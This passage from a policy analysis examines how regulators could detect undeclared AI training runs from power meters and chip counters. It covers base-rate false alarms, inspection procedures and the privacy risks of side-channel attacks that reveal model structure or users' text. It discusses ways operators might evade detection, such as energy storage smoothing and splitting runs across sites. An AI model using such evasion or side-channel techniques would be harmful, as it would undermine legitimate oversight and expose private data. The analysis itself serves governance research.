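The tracker detects a repeating pattern in the power draw, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads with similar patterns, including non-AI calculations run in a loop and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. They tested three classifiers that used more features than the tracker's score alone, and all three labelled each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time. One of the loads performed every step of training but discarded the updates, so no power meter could distinguish it from real training.

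Some ordinary inference may also have a rhythm. A company might use one group of servers only to read prompts, or run a model overnight on thousands of test questions. Both process similar batches one after another. The hardware can also produce a rhythm. On a single A100, the researchers found that the chip's power management caused a fluctuation of 0.31–0.45 cycles per second. They expect this to matter less in a large cluster, where the chips' controllers aren't synchronized. They suggest that a verifier keep a list of known rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments. But an operator who knew the list could adjust its training to match a rhythm on it.

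Many sites may be allowed to fine-tune models or train below a compute threshold, and the tracker would flag that work too. Its score measures how clearly a rhythm stands out, not how many operations the run used. To tell a small permitted run from a large prohibited one, the verifier would have to go back to total energy, with all the uncertainty that β describes.

### Evidence from real data centres

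Measurements from real sites support parts of the simulation. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of 160 documents, describes a year of grid measurements by the Virginia utility Dominion. They contained a fluctuation of about 0.40 cycles per second, which looked at first like a grid fault until longer analysis traced it to the workload of data centres. This frequency is within the tracker's range, and the utility detected it from outside the sites. Grid instruments of this type report 30 or 60 times a second, much faster than the tracker needs. But the fluctuation's frequency is also within the range of the A100's power-management fluctuation, so a verifier couldn't have identified the cause from the frequency alone.

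A rhythm must also remain detectable after passing through a data centre's power supplies. Kimpson and colleagues assume that it passes through unchanged. *Dynamic Modeling of Data Center Computing Loads for Power System Studies* (2026) tested this by feeding a recorded load from the MIT Supercloud cluster into a simulated facility. Fluctuations of one to two cycles per second reached the grid connection, and the power equipment amplified some of them. This suggests that ordinary power equipment won't mask the rhythm, although the facility in this test was also a simulation.

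The simulation of inference has less support, although the false-alarm rate depends on it. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of a cloud data centre that provides some indirect evidence. Peak draw there came within about 3% of the available power during training, because the chips peaked together, but only within about 21% during inference. The larger gap fits the assumption that separate inference requests don't produce one strong common rhythm.

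Vercellino and colleagues have also published their own measurements of training, fine-tuning and inference on H100 chips, taken ten times a second. Researchers could use them to check the tracker's false-alarm rate on real inference. But the largest training jobs used 16 servers with four chips each, and the readings came from the chips' counters. The team had to combine these readings in a model to represent a whole facility. Cheerla finds that almost all research on data centre oscillations relies on synthetic loads or on loads derived from chip readings.

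The most useful next experiment would be to put an external meter on a site that runs both training and inference, and check the results against the operator's labels. Kimpson and colleagues plan such a study but don't yet have the equipment. Until someone carries it out, the 96% figure measures only how well the tracker works on a simulated data centre.

### Power smoothing

Grid operators want data centres to remove the fluctuations that the tracker looks for. Power grids have natural frequencies at which small disturbances can grow. Shah and Sharma, in *Interconnection and Integration of Large Loads*, list several between 0.1 and 2 cycles per second, a range that includes the tracker's entire search band. Cheerla reports that the US utility Southern Company now limits a site's fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second to 10 megawatts. If a one-gigawatt site's power fell by 30% at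 every exchange, it would swing by 300 megawatts, and the site would have to remove well over 90% of that swing to comply.

Smoothing of this kind may not defeat the tracker. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated power equipment that removed half of the fluctuation near the training frequency, detection fell by no more than two percentage points. When the equipment removed 90% or more near the middle of the search band, detection fell to between 45% and 63%. They also simulated filler work that raises the power during exchanges, much like Meta's, and the tracker still found every run. A faint rhythm can stand out if there is little else in the band, because the tracker compares each frequency with others at the same moment.

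Meta's real system may be more thorough than the simulated filler, since it removed the visible pulses. But a curve that looks flat to an engineer could still contain a weak rhythm. Running the tracker on readings from such a site would show whether it does.

Energy storage is a more serious threat to detection. A battery or a large capacitor can charge while the chips exchange data and discharge while they compute, so the meter outside records a constant load. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) simulates a system that combines both and specifically suppresses fluctuations around 0.5 cycles per second. In the simulation, the site's draw stayed mostly between 120 and 130 megawatts. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of such systems, describes capacitors inside servers as attractive for smoothing changes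 that last less than a second. Storage doesn't slow training, and an operator can install it for legitimate reasons.

Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate storage large enough to flatten the load. They suggest putting the meter between the storage and the chips, where the rhythm is still present. A meter on the storage itself should also work, because the battery must charge and discharge in time with the training. Both placements are practical when the storage serves a whole building or a row of racks. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier needs many more meters, closer to the chips, and loses much of the convenience of facility metering. A monitoring agreement would therefore have to specify where storage may go, or give inspectors access to the power system behind it.

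### Training spread over several sites

A developer could divide a run among several sites so that each one looks small. If the chips at all the sites still exchange gradients at every step, a grid company can look for the rhythm that the sites share. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* proposes an index for this. It measures how much of the sites' combined fluctuation a single shared pattern can explain. For N sites that fluctuate equally strongly, with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the formula is:

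index = (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N

The index is 1/3 for three unrelated sites and 0.87 for three sites with a correlation of 0.8. The method raises an alarm when the index stays above its normal level, and it also shows which sites are contributing. It uses the once-a-second readings that grid companies already collect, which are too slow for the tracker but can show shared episodes lasting 10–30 seconds.

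The paper tested the method on a simulated grid with three data centres. It assumes that power use rises during gradient exchange, whereas Choukse and colleagues describe a drop. This difference shouldn't affect the result much, since the index depends only on whether power use at the sites changes together. Shared cooling cycles and daily demand also make power use at unrelated sites change together to some extent, so the grid company would need to learn how much this normally happens in each group of sites.

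Sites that use low-communication training methods would not share a step-to-step rhythm, which would make the index less useful. But if the chips within each site still work in lockstep, each site has its own rhythm that a meter there could detect. The size of the site matters little for this. In the simulations, the tracker found every run even when the main run's share of the AI power fell to 20%. A regulator would still need other evidence, such as customer records or network traffic, to show that the sites were training one model.

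Asynchronous training, in which the chips don't wait for each other, is harder to detect because it may have no regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues limit their claims to synchronous training. As a partial test, they simulated training with a cycle that drifted and slipped heavily, and their three classifiers detected between 47% and 100% of the traces. Reinforcement learning, which the simulations didn't include, could cause similar problems.

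## From a flag to a judgement of risk

The probability that a flagged job is undeclared training depends on both the detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of all monitored jobs that are undeclared training. If such jobs are rare, even an accurate detector flags more permitted jobs than prohibited ones.

### How many flags would be right

In the experiments with chip counters, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Suppose a verifier applies it once to each of 100,000 jobs, of which 1% are undeclared training and the rest are other work:

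1,000 × 0.989 = 989 true flags

99,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,029 false flags

989 ÷ (989 + 3,029) ≈ 25%

Three in four flags would point to permitted work. If only 0.1% of the jobs were undeclared training, there would be 99 true flags and about 3,057 false ones, so about 3% of flags would be correct. The real base rate is unknown, and a monitoring scheme that deters undeclared training would lower it.

In Rahman and Tajdari's own test, 97.4% of the flags were correct. The classifier and its error rates were the same, but 867 of the 1,404 runs were training, so there was far less permitted work to flag by mistake.

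Computer security has had this problem for decades. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the argument to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, which showed that detecting rare intrusions requires a very low false-alarm rate. Even so, the detector described in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which looks for attackers who misuse a computer's built-in tools, produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They later attributed this to the base rate.

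The 25% figure also assumes that the verifier checks each job only once, for half a minute. If it watched continuously and flagged a job after one suspicious window, it would flag about 98% of permitted jobs within an hour, assuming the errors were independent.

### Reducing false alarms

Repeated observation helps if the verifier waits for several flags. The table shows the results of requiring two, again for 100,000 jobs. The last row assumes that half of the false flags come from permitted jobs that look like training every time.

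| Rule | True and false flags at a 1% base rate | Share right | True and false flags at a 0.1% base rate | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 989 and 3,029 | 25% | 99 and 3,057 | 3% |
| Two flags, independent errors | 978 and 93 | 91% | 98 and 94 | 51% |
| Two flags, half the errors persistent | 978 and 1,538 | 39% | 98 and 1,552 | 6% |

Persistent errors are likely in practice. A server that only reads prompts does much the same work all day, so a classifier that wrongly labels it as training once will probably do so again. In the last row, about 1,500 false flags would remain however many times the verifier checked.

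Adding sensors raises a similar problem. Rahman and Tajdari argue that monitoring the chip, the cluster and the building forces an evader to fool all three. This is true if an alarm from any one sensor is enough to flag a job. But two sensors that each have the classifier's 3% false-positive rate, with independent errors, would then flag about 6% of permitted jobs. If the verifier flags a job only when both sensors agree, it gets the low false-alarm numbers in the second row of the table, but an evader has to fool only one sensor.

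Sensors that respond to the same physical cause tend to produce the same errors. Prompt reading resembles the forward pass of training both in the chip's counters and in its supply current, so a current probe may repeat the counters' error. Network traffic should be more useful as a second source, because reading prompts does not require servers to exchange gradients.

The verifier can also demand a higher probability of training before it acts, but it must first correct the classifier's probabilities for the base rate. Rahman and Tajdari weighted their examples so that training and other work counted equally. With that weighting, a well-calibrated score of 90% means the odds that a job is training are 9 to 1. If only 1% of jobs are undeclared training, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. The score would have to reach 99% for an even chance that the flag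 was right.

A higher threshold misses more real training, and it would probably miss disguised runs first, because disguise lowers their scores. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* recommends accepting more false positives and having analysts sort through them. Whether a regulator has enough staff for this depends on how long each flag takes to resolve. The 4,018 flags in the first example would occupy about two people for a year if each took an hour of staff time, and about 180 people if each required two inspectors on site for a week.

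It may take less work to check only the largest jobs. Suppose that 500 of the 100,000 jobs use enough chips to approach a compute threshold, and that 25 of those are undeclared training. The classifier would then raise about 25 true flags and 15 false ones. But the verifier would learn nothing about smaller runs, some of which may be dangerous.

### From one chip to 100,000

The signature check that Kimpson ran on a current probe raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. If a verifier watched 100,000 chips separately and each behaved the same way, the number of false alarms would be:

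100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 an hour

That is about three alarms a second, more than any inspectorate could investigate. The figure is only an illustration, though, because it comes from a single alarm on a chip that was idle almost the whole time. Kimpson's data are compatible with up to 0.6 alarms an hour for an idle chip, or 60,000 an hour across the 100,000 chips, and with anything from none to 630,000 an hour if the chips are generating text.

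The multiplication also counts every alarm as a separate event. In Kimpson's recordings, the only text-generation windows the check flagged came at the start of a run. If that also happened on other chips, restarting a chatbot across a whole site could set off thousands of alarms within seconds, all from the same cause. A verifier could group them and make one inquiry.

A large training run needs many chips at the same time, so the verifier could also ignore scattered alarms. Suppose 0.1% of chips, or 100 out of 100,000, are giving false alarms at any moment. If the verifier responded only when more than 1,000 chips were giving alarms at once, it would almost never respond to a false alarm, unless something affected many chips together. An operator could hide a run on 1,000 H100s from this rule, but those chips would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

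Even with only one meter per building, a verifier that treated every five-minute window separately would get about three false alarms a day from each building at the 1% false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues used in their simulations. Their method of accumulating evidence across windows avoids this, but its low false-alarm rate is guaranteed only if the windows are independent. They warn that false alarms at a real site could be more correlated, for example because the same background work continues for weeks. Evidence from a harmless but steady rhythm would then accumulate until it set off the alarm. The verifier would need to set the alarm threshold using readings from that site.

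### Training and dangerous training

If further checks confirm that a flagged job is training, the verifier knows roughly when it ran, on how many chips, and perhaps how much computation it used. The verifier still doesn't know what data the model learned from, what the developer wants it for, or what it will be able to do.

Rahman and Tajdari present the lack of content in their readings as a privacy benefit, but it also limits what a verifier can conclude about risk. If a developer trains the same model once on medical textbooks and once on malicious software, using the same settings and chips, the power draw should be almost identical, even though the resulting models could pose very different risks.

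The amount of computation used in training is only a weak guide to a model's abilities. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between training computation and risk isn't stable, and that more computation doesn't always mean more risk. Ansari's earlier survey of hardware mechanisms cites Puri's findings that models well below current thresholds can pose significant safety risks, and that lowering the thresholds to catch them would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and commercial work.

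Whether a company has broken a reporting rule is therefore a separate question from whether its training run is dangerous. A company that trains a large weather model without declaring it may break the rule and harm nobody. Another company could stay within every size limit while teaching an existing model something dangerous.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and inference

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, is the clearest example of a small run that can matter. Ansari's hardware survey cites an estimate that it typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, 1% is 10^24 FLOP, which the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would finish in about seven hours and 1,000 of them in 29 days. *Beyond Training* notes that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. But fine-tuning is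 so common that a regulator would learn very little from flagging every case, and the readings from a run don't show whether the developer is adding a safeguard or removing one.

Reinforcement learning mixes inference and training in one run, because the model writes answers between weight updates. The measured share of time spent writing them varies widely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found 49% for a model with 32 billion weights, and 58% when the answers contained longer reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a model learning to program and 91% for one learning mathematics, rising above 95% when the limit on answer length was 32,000 tokens or more. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which built reasoning models for Cantonese, the share for the larger of two models rose from 23% in the first stage of reinforcement learning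 to 87% in the second.

This later training can also use more computing than the stages before it. The Cantonese project spent 1,697 chip-hours on reinforcement learning and 327 on its other training stages combined, not counting the pre-training of the models it started from.

For the project's larger model, a second-stage step typically lasted about 15 minutes, and the chips spent 13 of those generating text. A half-minute reading would therefore show only inference about 87% of the time. Over an hour, at most about 16 of the 120 half-minute windows could contain signs of a weight update. An ordinary inference job would produce about four false flags in the same hour at Rahman and Tajdari's error rate. A verifier that counted flags over several hours could probably tell the two jobs apart, if the false flags occurred at random. Kimpson detected short episodes of training between periods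 of inference, which is also somewhat encouraging, although reinforcement learning has much longer gaps between updates.

A developer can also generate the text and update the weights on separate chips, so most of the chips might run only inference. The verifier would have to notice that these chips kept receiving new weights, which an ordinary chatbot server doesn't. In the first stage of the Cantonese project, preparing for text generation took 15% of the smaller model's time, and part of that was transferring updated weights. Transfers that slow might be visible in network traffic, but none of the experiments with chip counters or current probes tested this.

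Heavy use of computation at inference is even harder to fit into a scheme that looks for training, because the weights never change. A model can often give better answers by reasoning for longer, or by producing many answers and selecting the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari suggests, with illustrative numbers, that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer makes up the difference at inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) agrees that this could defeat thresholds for training, but notes that many of the techniques available at the time stopped helping beyond a certain point. A model at the level of GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times more inference.

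One response is to include inference in the measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a rough estimate of ability that adds the logarithms of the two amounts of computation, each with its own weighting:

a × log(training computation) + b × log(inference computation)

If a and b are equal, 100 times more inference makes up for 100 times less training. But a verifier couldn't calculate this from chip readings alone, because a site that answers a million short questions may use as much computation as one that spends a week on a single hard problem, even though the second gets much more ability out of the same model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers counting all the computation used to develop and run a model, and concludes that this would be more intrusive than looking for large training runs because the regulator would have to learn what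 the computation was for.

These developments make an "inference" label less reassuring than most monitoring proposals assume. Ansari warns in a hardware survey that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for governance. I expect it to remain useful for detecting pre-training, which still requires large numbers of chips to work in step, but a regulator concerned about models' abilities would also have to test the models.

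### Forecasting a run's final size

A verifier could act sooner if it could predict from a run's first few days how large the run would become. Little research has been published on this, or on forecasting what a site's activity should look like in the coming weeks.

The closest proposal is a simple accounting scheme by Egan and Heim, described in Ansari's hardware survey. Cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold. In the example with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a warning at 25% of 10^26 FLOP would come after about a week, leaving roughly three weeks to investigate. The whole run would take 39 days at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%.

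Such a warning shows how much computation a customer may have used, but not how much more they intend to use. A run that has reached a quarter of the threshold might be nearly finished, or it might grow much larger. To estimate the odds, researchers would need records of many completed runs, including their final size. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out that companies don't necessarily disclose, or even track, the exact amount of computation used in training.

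*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) uses partial data to forecast which training runs will fail. It relies on statistics from inside the training process, which an outside verifier normally can't see. Even for this less contentious purpose, the paper recommends that a person review each case rather than that runs be stopped automatically, because a false prediction could end a run that would have recovered.

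### An alarm as the start of an inquiry

Nuclear inspectors have long worked with signals that might indicate a violation but usually don't. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines an anomaly as an unusual observable condition that might result from the diversion of nuclear material or the misuse of safeguarded items. The term also covers problems that prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion about a country. A discrepancy is an inconsistency, for example between an operator's records and what inspectors observe. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, an older report from a programme of technical assistance to the agency, notes that both normally have innocent causes. Inspectors look for such a cause or another satisfactory explanation, and if they can't find one, the agency may determine that declared material is missing.

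If a verifier of AI chips treated alarms in the same way, as Kimpson suggests, it might first compare an alarm with the operator's declaration and the site's maintenance records, then ask the operator for an explanation. If doubts remained, the verifier could consult other sensors, re-run some of the declared work or, where the law allows, inspect the site. At that stage it could also ask about the training data, the purpose and the results of any safety tests, which it needs to judge the risk.

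A procedure like this makes a high share of false flags more tolerable, because most would lead only to a question. It would also help if operators submitted their declarations before they knew of any alarm. Some nuclear facilities already send the IAEA near-real-time "mailbox declarations" of their operations, which inspectors can check at short notice. An AI company could similarly submit its list of jobs each day, which would make it harder to invent an explanation after an alarm.

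The IAEA's examples of possible anomalies include refusing inspectors access and tampering with their equipment. An AI agreement could likewise treat a disconnected sensor or a refusal to answer questions as grounds for further investigation. The verifier would then have a reason to act even if the operator had left it with no readings to classify.

The comparison with nuclear inspections has limits. Ansari's hardware survey notes that nuclear material is radioactive, so inspectors can detect it at borders, whereas AI chips give off no such signal and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. The nuclear timetable is also too slow. The IAEA usually reports the results of an inspection to the country concerned within 60 days, and reviews its conclusions about each country once a year. A training run of 29 days would be over before the first report arrived, so an AI verifier would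 need the operator's explanation, and any inspection that followed, within days.

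## What activity data reveals about those monitored

Rahman and Tajdari's monitoring program reads nine chip counters, which give no access to a model's weights, training data, code or hyperparameters (design choices such as the number of layers). They describe the monitoring as privacy-preserving for that reason, but an observer can often infer more from a reading than it contains, and some of that is valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. How much an observer can learn depends mainly on which signal the verifier records and how often.

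### What a plain record of activity discloses

For a developer, the main risk is that a competitor learns how its work is going. A rival with two weeks of power readings from the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could estimate, assuming 40% utilisation, that the run had reached about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The rhythm of the power draw would show the length of each training step, and a change in the rhythm could reveal that a fault had slowed the run. Readings from individual chips would also show how often the run restarts and how much of the time the chips are idle. From this, the rival could estimate how efficiently the developer trains and roughly when a new model might appear.

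The memory counter can also reveal a model's approximate size. If memory use jumps by 26 gigabytes when a chip loads a model, an observer could guess that the model has about 13 billion weights, at two bytes each. Serving software that immediately reserves the rest of the memory would hide the jump, but not all software does this.

Cloud customers are in a different position, because their provider already knows how many chips they rent and when. Heim and colleagues call such billing and usage data non-confidential because providers largely have it already. But a customer may still not want a government to know that it has tripled its computing or stopped training. Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to phone companies, which some governments require to keep records of their customers' activities. Phone records also illustrate the privacy problem, because they show who called whom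 even though they don't contain the conversations.

Basic activity data poses less risk to people who use a chatbot. A busy chip handles many people's requests together, so its power draw mostly reflects total demand. Users' privacy is at risk if someone can recover text or personal details, which takes more than basic activity data.

Governments may worry about what the data reveals about their own sites. A sudden rise in computing at a military or intelligence facility could alert a rival, which might supply some of the inspectors under an international agreement. Heim and colleagues also warn that oversight of US cloud companies could affect the companies' business abroad, including with foreign public bodies.

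### Recovering a model's structure

Side-channel researchers have recovered the structure of neural networks as well as chip activity. In 2022, Maia, Xiao and colleagues, in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, reconstructed networks from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable, using a $3 sensor. Each type of operation left its own pattern, with a sharp drop between operations. Their program recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. It also estimated the settings of convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition, with 96–97% accuracy. The signal depended on the type and size of the operations, not the input values, so it didn't expose the data that the network was processing.

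Developers often treat a model's structure as a trade secret. Someone who knows that structure can build a similar model and use it to find inputs that fool the original.

Maia and colleagues had to place their sensor within millimetres of the cable. *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, by Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), describes a similar method that works from several metres away. They used equipment that fits in a backpack to record radio emissions near 5 gigahertz, whose strength varies with the chip's memory traffic. Across five consumer chips, they identified a model's layers with 97.6% accuracy and estimated hyperparameters with 94.0% accuracy. On the chip they used for distance tests, layer accuracy was at least 86.7% at five metres but 42.3% at seven. The method also worked through wood, glass and concrete walls.

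Both studies recorded inference on single chips, and Xiao and colleagues leave models spread over several chips to future work. A power meter would not pick up these radio emissions. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* lists an antenna beside the rack among the sensors a verifier could use, so a developer would have good reason to ask what that antenna could record.

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the privacy claim because it used the chip's own power and temperature readings. Its program identified a language model's family with 95% accuracy and a vision model's with 91%, using two-minute recordings made through Nvidia's standard tools without administrator rights. The program was trained on other recordings of the same published models, so it wouldn't necessarily reveal the design of an unfamiliar one, but it could still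 show that a customer was running a particular open model.

Chaudhuri and colleagues took seven readings a second, whereas Rahman and Tajdari take one, but the lower rate may protect the operator less than it appears to. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) describes NVML's power reading as a one-second average, which is too coarse to resolve short steps of inference. If the same was true of the chip that Chaudhuri and colleagues used, the extra readings added little, and the differences between models would probably still be visible at one reading a second.

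Another of Rahman and Tajdari's counters measures traffic between the chip and its host computer. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, Veiled Pathways, that used readings of this traffic to identify which language model someone else was running on the same chip. The nine counters don't record hyperparameters, but together they could reveal them by identifying a model whose hyperparameters are public.

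### Recovering users' text and personal details

Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a program to reconstruct text from these selections alone. The model they studied has 24 layers and selects four of 32 experts in each. The program recovered 91.2% of the tokens in passages of 32 tokens.

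This is possible because the selections carry far more information than it takes to identify a token. Identifying one of the model's 201,088 possible tokens takes fewer than 18 bits. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, so the selections carry at most 15.1 bits per layer, or 363 bits over 24 layers. Since some combinations are chosen more often than others, Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the real upper limit is 206 bits.

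Nuriyev and Kulp started with a complete record of the router's selections in every layer and made no physical measurement. A power reading taken once a second is far less detailed. If a chip running their model processes 1,000 tokens in a second, the reading combines 24,000 separate selections into one number.

Developers may place a mixture-of-experts model's experts on different chips, and Nuriyev and Kulp point out that an observer could then infer from the active chips which experts were selected. A verifier whose network taps logged traffic between chips in enough detail to separate the tokens might therefore collect something close to the users' text. A log of total traffic per minute would carry much less risk.

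Fu and colleagues found that, in favourable conditions, they could infer a user's age from the power draw of a whole A100, even though the model was running in a separate partition of the chip. They studied models that compress part of a conversation into a fixed-size memory, called recurrent state, and all the private histories were artificial. They knew which model was running, had reference recordings for people of known age, and could repeat the same public questions in the user's session. A verifier that passively records a busy chatbot has none of these advantages.

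The studies differ widely in the access they needed:

| Study | Signal | Readings per second | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Magnetic field within millimetres of the power cable | 47,000 | Layers and their settings |
| Xiao and colleagues | Radio emissions, up to about 6 metres away | 8 million | Layers and their settings |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | The chip's own power and temperature readings | 7 | Which known model was running |
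| Fu and colleagues | The chip's own power readings | Combined over repeated questions | A user's age |
| Nuriyev and Kulp | A complete record of expert selections | No physical measurement | Most of the text |

None of the five recovered a model's weights, though Gargiulo and Kulp cite side-channel research that did.

### How little a verifier needs to collect

A verifier can reduce these risks by collecting less data, as long as it can still detect training. In the simulations, detecting training from a building's power meter required at least about two readings a second.

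A building meter also measures many chips together, which protects some users more than others. Kimpson and colleagues expect the combined fluctuations of N independent sources to grow roughly in proportion to the square root of N, and those of N synchronised chips to grow in proportion to N. With 10,000 chips, independent jobs would together fluctuate about 100 times as much as one chip, and a training run 10,000 times as much. The large training run is therefore easier to detect than small customers' jobs, which is roughly what a verifier wants. However, measuring the chips together does not hide the length of that run's training steps.

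Current probes collect far more data than classification requires. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256. But this still left 38,000 readings a second, not much below the 47,000 that Maia and colleagues used to recover whole networks. Maia and colleagues say that a lower rate would make short operations hard to capture, so the reduced recording might obscure some layers, but it wouldn't reliably hide a model's structure.

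A much slower probe might distinguish training from inference while recording less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp found that inference and the phases of a training step differ most clearly in fluctuations below 200 cycles per second. Capturing those takes just over 400 readings a second, about a hundredth of the lowest rate they tested. The probe would also need a physical filter to remove faster fluctuations before recording. The operator could inspect this filter instead of trusting the verifier's software to discard the extra detail.

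For 100,000 chips, the choice of sensor makes an enormous difference to how much data exists to leak:

| Arrangement | Numbers recorded per day |
|---|---|
| A current probe on each chip, 10 million readings a second | About 86 quadrillion |
| The same probes, thinned 256-fold | About 330 trillion |
| Nine counters on each chip, once a second | About 78 billion |
| One building meter, twice a second | 172,800 |
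| One yes-or-no result for the site every five minutes | 288 |

The verifier could also take readings only some of the time. Suppose it reads a job's chip counters for one random half-minute every hour, which is less than 1% of the time. If the operator trains in secret for a tenth of the day, the chance that at least one of the day's 24 checks falls during the training is 1 − 0.9^24, or 92%. But the verifier would take longer to become confident, and might need several days to tell this job from a permitted one. At the error rates of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, a permitted job would produce about five false flags a week, and the job with secret training about 21 flags in total.

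### Keeping the readings on site

The readings can stay on site. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier reduces about 49 million readings to 30 numbers before classifying them. A device on site could do the same, delete the readings and send the verifier only the result.

If a device regularly reports whether chips are training, even yes-or-no answers reveal the dates of every run. It is better for the device to report whether the work matches the operator's declaration. The verifier must still receive the declaration, but the operator can see exactly what information it is sharing.

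The operator also has to trust that the device isn't hiding stolen information in its answers. A one-bit answer every five minutes adds up to 8,352 bits over a 29-day run, or about one kilobyte. A rigged device could use this to leak a short description of a model's structure, but not a trillion weights, which take up about two terabytes. With one answer a day, only 29 bits would leave the site. The verifier would then lose much of the benefit of real-time monitoring, though it could still allow the device to send an alarm immediately.

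The main difficulty with reporting only a result is that it doesn't help anyone investigate an alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 3% of permitted windows, somebody has to find out why, and the operator may want the original readings to prove its innocence. The operator could keep the readings in sealed storage and give the verifier a hash of them, as Shavit proposed for snapshots of the weights. After an alarm, the verifier could demand the readings and check that nobody had altered them, without having held a copy beforehand.

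A verifier could detect training without keeping most activity data for long. Kimpson and colleagues' method for combining evidence over a day needs only a running total, so the device could delete each five-minute window after scoring it. But they recommend setting the alarm threshold using readings taken at the site when no training is under way, and the verifier would have to keep those longer. Deleting everything else would also make it impossible to check months later who trained a model that has caused harm.

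### Attested software and cryptographic proofs

Attestation can show the operator and the verifier which program the monitoring device is running. It doesn't show that the program is harmless, so the operator would want to read the code first. The verifier would want to keep the classifier secret, because studying it makes evasion easier. They could divide the device into two parts. The operator would inspect the part that limits what leaves the site, and the classifier would stay secret in the other part, with its output passing through the first.

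Monitoring through the chip's own counters also needs attested software on the chip. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* notes that this software doesn't exist yet.

In response to Chaudhuri and colleagues, Nvidia said that operators should disable telemetry in security-sensitive settings, including confidential computing and chips divided among several customers. Yet Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing could one day let customers prove facts about their training without revealing their data. To combine telemetry with confidential computing, the chip would need to send its readings to the verifier by a protected route and hide them from other customers. Fu and colleagues recall that the Linux operating system has already limited access to a processor's power readings, after researchers used them to recover encryption keys.

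Cryptographic proofs would let an operator reveal even less. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. For example, an operator might prove that a particular model produced certain answers while keeping the model's weights secret.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* lists weaknesses in several such methods. Proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation, and a "hollow" model can pass some proofs of inference with little computation. Other proofs establish that the chips did at least a certain amount of declared work, but set no upper limit on undeclared work. A proof about declared work can protect an honest operator's secrets, but the verifier still needs meters or counters to look for undeclared work.

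### The risk of a central store

The most serious exposure could come from combining the records of many sites. A database of where chips are, who uses them and how busy they are would be worth attacking even if it contained no model. A thief could use it to find a site about to finish a large run, and a saboteur could use it to time an interruption to do the most damage. It would also reveal where expensive hardware is kept, since a 100,000-chip cluster is worth $3 billion at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume.

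In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) opposes the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location tracking for export-controlled chips, on security grounds. Hoefer argues that any tracking system would immediately become a cybersecurity weakness. Attackers could manipulate location beacons and features that report back to a server, and the resulting records could do more "to broadcast sensitive locations than to protect them". Hoefer also expects responsible US companies to bear most of the cost.

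The argument about sensitive locations is stronger for smaller or secret facilities, and for records that link a particular chip to a customer, than for the largest commercial sites, which draw too much power to stay hidden. Hoefer's preferred alternatives include closer monitoring of cloud infrastructure and of how customers use their chips, but a database of that activity could reveal more than a list of locations.

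Heim and colleagues propose leaving detailed records with each cloud company. An attacker who broke into the regulator's systems would then find only summaries, but the cloud companies' records would still be targets. A regulator that looked only at the largest customers could also miss a developer who had split a run among several providers.

Catching such a developer requires linking its accounts, so providers would have to share some data. Each provider could report a customer's identity and total computation once the total passed a set amount, such as 10^24 FLOP in a month. In the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run divided among five providers, each would handle 2 × 10^25 FLOP and would have to report it. The central database would hold a few numbers for each large customer, with no chip locations or second-by-second readings. A developer could still avoid detection by using false identities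 or many more providers, so a regulator that chose this design would accept some missed runs in exchange for a less dangerous database.

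## Legal limits on monitoring

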